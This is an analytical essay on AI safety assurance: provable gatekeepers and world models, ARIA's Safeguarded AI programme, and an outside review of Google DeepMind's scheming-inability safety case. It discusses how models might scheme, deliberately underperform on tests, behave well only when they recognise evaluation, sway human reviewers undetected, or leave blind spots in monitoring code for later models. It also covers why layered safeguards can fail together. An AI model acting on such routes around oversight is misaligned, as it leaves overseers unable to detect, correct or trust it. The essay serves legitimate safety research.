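Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that physics alone can't show whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on facts about human cells. They propose to infer those facts from observations and to allow generously for what remains unknown. That works for the grid, where a controller can still do its job with an allowance of 500 megawatts. For an unfamiliar molecule, a realistic allowance would have to include both harmless and deadly effects, so the verifier would reject every new molecule. Omohundro accepts this result, saying that people should not be exposed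 to systems whose safety is unclear. That rule is reasonable for DNA machines, but it would forbid most useful answers from a general-purpose assistant.

Dickson also asked how the owner of a DNA machine could know that it matches the one described in the proof and has no hidden defects or altered parts. Omohundro proposes tracking parts and maintenance with tamper-resistant records. Ammann, who supports the general approach, still lists this as an open problem.

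### Whether the difficulty has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, raised three objections. The first is that a model with even a few billion weights is far too large to verify. This is true, but it doesn't apply to a gatekeeper that checks a small controller or a single plan instead of the large model.

The second is that a world model only moves the problem, because developers now have to convince people that the model matches reality. The ε + δ bound supports this, because nearly all the remaining risk is in δ. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

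Moving the difficulty into the world model can still help if it is easier to examine there. An electrical engineer who knows nothing about neural networks can object that one storm might stop both power stations. Dalrymple and colleagues count this as an advantage, since regulators and the public can challenge assumptions that developers have written down. For a chatbot, however, the world model would have to predict how millions of people will act on the chatbot's advice, which is at least as hard as judging the chatbot itself.

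The third objection is that proven tools can't replace work on the safety of general AI. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary programs can match machine learning at what it does best, and notes that a tool becomes an agent once someone puts it in a loop and lets it act on its own answers. A gatekeeper could still check each action, but only where someone has written an adequate model.

In reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker needs to predict the result of only one plan, while a verifier has to cover every plan the AI might propose. They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit.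 This second point is sound, but it shows only that other methods have the same weakness.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

In 2024, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the UK government, began its Safeguarded AI programme under David Dalrymple. The programme was to be the largest test of these ideas. Its budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, and it is due to end in late 2027.

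The programme's original aim was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. One part would develop the mathematics and software for world models, specifications and certificates. A second would give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to train AI for the task. A third would test the gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

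In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million part. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. The money went to a broader set of open-source tools.

In 2026, ARIA also dropped the planned second round of industrial applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. It said that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous models might not become openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. Ammann's plan also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

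ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, describes the new approach. Three to six teams will build security software with machine-checked proofs, and an independent team will attack it, looking for weaknesses that the proofs don't cover. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks of building, one of attacks and one of review.

The results so far are modest. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of funded theory projects has 22 entries, many of them in abstract mathematics. One application project team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains and identified promising uses. ARIA had not yet announced the winners of the first cybersecurity call as of December 2026, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. It has reported no gatekeeper in real use and no certified controller on a working power grid.

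ARIA attributed the change of direction to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not to trouble with world models, so the change doesn't prove that Dickson was right. But the programme moved to the area where world models are easiest to write, since engineers designed the computers being modelled. ARIA estimates that purely technical attacks account for only 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The rest comes from attacks that involve people or suppliers, which proofs about code don't cover. The original claim about physical systems remains untested.

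### What cheaper proofs change

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that proving even simple properties of software took a lot of specialist work. That objection is now much weaker. ARIA's call cites a test in which ordinary language models wrote verified programs for 82% of specifications in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries went much further.

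Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would help enough with models and specifications, where most of the difficulty lies. A better prover can lower ε, or prove the same ε for a larger system, but it can't detect that the power stations share a weakness or that the battery will run out.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI can also help with δ by criticising specifications and finding cases where two versions disagree. Ammann wants tools that point out hidden assumptions. How much AI can help depends on how easily someone can compare the model with the real system. AI agents can run a program thousands of times and correct their description of it within hours. Checking a model of a power grid means waiting for rare storms and breakdowns, and checking a model of a new drug requires a clinical trial.

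ARIA's attack weeks could produce some of the missing evidence. If the attackers recorded whether each successful attack exploited an error in a proof, a gap in the specification or a false assumption about the machine, ARIA could estimate how often proven software fails for reasons outside the proof.

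## A safety case for a frontier model and its outside review

A proof is useful only if its assumptions hold in the real world, and a clean test result only if it carries over to real use. A safety case has to justify both as part of a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind published one for a frontier model in 2025. In April 2026, outside reviewers found that its test results gave only weak support for conclusions about real use. They also found no evidence that the safeguards it relied on would fail independently of one another, which matters for any plan that combines several imperfect safeguards.

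### How a safety case is built

Developers of aircraft systems, medical devices and defence software have to make safety cases, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The developer must show that the product stays within the regulator's limit on risk. In aviation, rail and nuclear energy, companies keep the case up to date while the system is in use.

A safety case is structured as a tree, with the main claim at the top. Arguments divide that claim into smaller claims that together imply it, then divide those again until evidence can support each one directly. For a lift, the main claim might be that the cabin will not fall. The smaller claims are that the cable can carry ten times the load and that a brake will stop the cabin if the cable snaps, and the evidence is a test of each. The argument is that the cabin can fall only if both the cable and the brake fail.

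A defeater is a reason to doubt any part of the tree. For example, someone who accepts both lift tests could still object that the same firm maintains the cable and the brake, so both will wear out if it skips its inspections. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that a safety case can also leave out an important risk.

### A case built on missing abilities

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented their safety case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (May 2025). It concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that conflict with the developer's intentions. Showing that a model has no such aims is very hard, so the case argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading model, lacked the abilities to do severe harm even if it had them. In outline:

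- **Top claim:** the model could not cause severe harm in its stated deployment, even if it were misaligned.
  - **What harm requires:** the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and how people are using it.
    - People under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and an AI would face oversight at least as strong. The case cites threat modelling and examples.
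    - Scheming takes some situational awareness. The case cites expert consensus.
  - **What the model lacks:** it is missing at least one of the two abilities.
    - It does worse than people on five tests of stealth.
    - It fails most of eleven tests of situational awareness.

The logic is valid. If harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks one can't cause it. The safety case therefore depends heavily on the claim that harm requires both. Suppose each set of tests has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing the model, independently of the other. If harm requires both abilities, the case fails only when both sets are wrong, which has a 1% chance. If either ability is enough, the case fails when at least one set is wrong, which has a 19% chance.

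### The outside review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the argument by six people with backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, the non-profit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Some had not worked on safety cases before.

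The reviewers used a method called Assurance 2.0, which requires a case to leave no credible doubt that could change its conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. They then checked every step of the argument, described the system it was meant to cover, and worked out how that system might cause harm. Finally, they built counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case doesn't justify its conclusion. They set out to show that the system was unsafe because a developer who writes its own case tends to look for reasons that it is safe.

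They described the system as having eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who can stop it. The tests covered only the language model, but the other components can supply what it lacks. Its instructions might contain the facts it would otherwise have to discover, and software that links many harmless-looking steps might hide a harmful plan. The reviewers therefore thought that either ability alone could be enough, and wanted the case to show that the model lacked both.

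The reviewers' first counter-case was about the tests. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness measured essentially the same ability, and only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. The model might also have underperformed on purpose, a possibility that Google DeepMind acknowledged but did not rule out. The reviewers concluded that the results were moderate evidence that the model lacked the behaviours tested, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use.

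Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to make one. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its approach to misalignment exploratory and sets no explicit criteria for acceptable risk. One would not expect a research paper to include everything the reviewers found missing. But the company cited the case in its published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it was reasonable to ask how much the case could support.

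### Reliance on human oversight

In the second counter-case, Barrett and colleagues gave five reasons to doubt Google DeepMind's comparison with human employees. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need comparable skill to do so.

The case doesn't describe the oversight, including who reviews the model's work, who can stop it or how quickly. It is also unclear whether "internal deployment" means within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

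Ordinary oversight has also failed to prevent very costly mistakes by people who weren't hiding anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The reviewers counted a loss of $1 billion as severe. The CrowdStrike loss is well above that, though the Knight loss is below it. Both cases show that a single harmful change can get through, and a saboteur could make one that looks like an honest mistake. Because both were accidents, they don't show how often deliberate sabotage succeeds.

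AI systems are harder to oversee than employees. They work faster, produce more than people can read, and may be so good at a narrow task that a reviewer can't follow what they did. Thousands of copies of a model also share the same weights, so they all have the same faults.

Companies will probably watch AI less closely than the safety case assumes, because review is expensive and trust grows with experience. Many users of programming agents have already switched off their permission prompts.

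Finally, reviewers get tired, hurry and are prone to automation bias. The model can also influence them. In one of Google DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected.

Phuong and colleagues had listed several of these problems as possible defeaters, but still expected the case to hold for models released within about four months. They didn't estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable. Barrett and colleagues suggest limiting the claim to a deployment with specified oversight and measuring how well that oversight works under realistic attack. The case would then rest on a catch rate instead of an analogy, and would be much stronger if that rate were high. Testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, which suggests that the rate might not be high.

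### Reliance on testing the product alone

The third counter-case argues that tests of a model are not enough without evidence about the organisation that runs it. Barrett and colleagues describe four gaps, any one of which they consider enough to undermine confidence:

- **Updates.** Developers change models continually, and a result for one version doesn't guarantee anything about the next.
- **The testing software.** It may contain errors. A model that helps to write a company's code might also be able to tamper with it.
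- **Governance.** Nothing in the case commits the company to maintaining its oversight under commercial pressure, or gives anyone the authority to block a release.
- **Competence and culture.** Phuong and colleagues described some of their own thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary". In other industries, the people who set such thresholds must show that they are qualified to do so.

The gap about updates is the easiest to close, since a developer can repeat the tests whenever the model changes. Evidence about governance is harder to judge because a company can write an escalation procedure that nobody follows. Similarly, Poland's employment offices gave advisers override authority that they seldom felt free to use. An inspector would need records of what happened when someone objected to a release.

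The review reports no reply from Google DeepMind to any of the counter-cases. The company clarified what it meant by the top claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft.

Google DeepMind has changed its policy since the original case. In a note added to its framework announcement on 17 April 2026, it introduced "tracked capability levels" (Google DeepMind, 2025), and version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* has one for stealth and situational awareness. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls this level's definition vague and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

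### Why the layers cannot simply be multiplied

A developer might accept that every safeguard is weak and use several together, a strategy called defence in depth. In *Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) compare the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, so that one slice stops what gets through another. They report that developers have adopted this strategy because each technique has limits.

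The picture assumes that the holes don't line up. Suppose that each of n checks misses a share m of real faults. If the misses are independent, a share mⁿ gets past them all, so three checks that each miss 10% let through 0.1%. Now suppose that a shared cause disables every check in a share s of cases. The share that gets through is then

s + (1 − s) × mⁿ

With s at 5%, three checks let through about 5.1%, some 50 times as much.

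| Number of checks | Faults that get through, independent checks | With a shared cause in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

If each of three checks misses 10% of faults overall, and half of those misses come from a shared cause, about 5% of faults get past all three. Adding more checks that share this cause can never bring the total below 5%. Measuring each check separately would not reveal the problem. A developer has to run every check on the same faults and count how many all of them miss. Among 1,000 planted faults, that would be about one if the checks were independent and about 50 with the shared cause.

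Several causes could plausibly disable more than one safeguard:

- **Evaluation awareness.** A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test can spoil behavioural tests, audits and trials of a monitor all at once. It can also spoil the count of planted faults, since that is another test.
- **The same AI in several roles.** *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that AI writes, defends and tests. If the same kind of model does all three jobs, a flaw that it tends to introduce may be one that it also tends to overlook. The paper cites evidence that the errors of different models become more alike as the models improve.
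- **Safety tools written by AI.** Barrett and colleagues describe how a model could leave a small blind spot in a company's monitoring code, which a more capable successor might exploit months later.
- **Commercial pressure.** A company in a hurry may shorten its tests, relax its alarms and give its reviewers less time, all in the same month.

Google DeepMind put the chance of both sets of tests going wrong at 1%. This assumed that they go wrong independently, but a model that deliberately underperformed would probably do so on both. If they always went wrong together, the chance would be 10%.

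Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions under which they might fail. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions but differ enough for some combinations to be worth pursuing. Their analysis is theoretical and mostly covers ways of training models, so it doesn't provide a value for s.

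They also argue that researchers should often favour a technique that fails for different reasons over a more reliable one that fails for the same reasons. Suppose a developer already has a check that misses 10% of faults. Adding a second check that misses 5%, all of which the first also misses, leaves 5% of faults undetected. Adding an independent check that misses 30% instead leaves 3% undetected. A proved barrier around an agent is valuable partly because it fails for different reasons than human review and behavioural tests do.

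### Whether behavioural tests can support what the law asks

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, make a more general objection to safety cases like Google DeepMind's. They argue that laws and guidelines increasingly expect evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and won't escape control, while the usual tests observe only its outputs. A model that hides an objective throughout testing produces the same record as one that has none. They call a safety claim "fragile" if outsiders can't repeat the check or the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim.

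They consider behavioural tests sufficient for measuring bias or showing that a model has some ability, but insufficient for ruling out deception or a hidden objective.

The argument is correct for a model that hides its objective perfectly. But if a model with a hidden objective would occasionally reveal it, and testers would recognise when it did, a long run of clean tests is evidence that the model has no such objective. A clean record can't show how good the model is at hiding, however. "Cannot verify" is a fair description of tests used alone, but tests can still provide evidence.

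Evidence from inside the model has the same limitation, since a probe that can't detect an objective gives the same reading whether or not the objective is there. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that interpretability isn't mature enough to fill the gap. They cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate, but the answers were already known to be deceptive. They also cite Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, but the losing team lacked other resources as well as interpretability tools.

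The claim about what governance requires is less secure than the claim about tests. It comes from a review of 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, of which Seth and Sankarapu checked only four against the original text. They also infer what evidence each document presumes, and accept that a company may be able to comply by documenting its procedures. If so, the documents don't clearly require proof that hidden objectives are absent.

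They propose a trial in which a developer makes a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons. The developer would support the claim with a probe, an experiment that switches off parts of the network to see which ones cause the refusals, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would repeat all three tests on secure hardware and publish the result, whatever it was. They think parts of this are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but not for the largest models.

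The trial would make such evidence repeatable, which would be progress. But it covers only claims that a verifier can check on a set of examples, so it leaves out the claim that worried Seth and Sankarapu most, that a model has no hidden objective. Their simplest recommendation is more useful in the short term. They want lawmakers to separate claims that tests can settle from claims that something is absent, and to require different evidence for each.

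Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their position if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model. The audit that identified three sabotaging models from their transcripts is a step in that direction, but those models did not try to hide.

### What the Singapore Consensus ranks as needed

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out areas of broad agreement among more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes. Its assessments of interpretability and formal verification are cautious.

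It reports that some developers use interpretability tools to supplement their tests and to monitor models in use, but that it is unclear how much practical value the tools add or whether they do better than simpler methods. The main goal it sets for this research is to establish whether they do.

It concludes that present methods of quantitative verification, which include formal proofs and calculated limits on the probability of harm, can't give strong assurance about how frontier models behave. It describes proving properties of AI-written code and of the software that confines a model as more promising. Claude's proofs for 123 libraries, announced three months later, support the claim about code.

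The executive summary names three kinds of research as critical. Two concern misuse, one by preventing it and limiting the damage, and the other by making open-weight models safer. For the third, on AI that resists oversight, the summary calls for tests that still work when a model recognises them, control methods that a model can't easily undermine, and ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI. The list doesn't mention interpretability or quantitative verification by name, although each has its own section in the main report.

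The third priority matters most for safety cases because it deals with two of the most likely shared causes of failure. Casper and Mindermann call the unverified alignment of AI overseers a core research gap. They also suggest combining several control methods and trying to quantify the probability that the combination works, which would require measuring how often the methods fail together.

Better methods won't help if companies don't use them. The Consensus says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that audits of how AI companies manage safety are still uncommon. This supports the reviewers' complaint that Google DeepMind's case covered the model but not the organisation around it.
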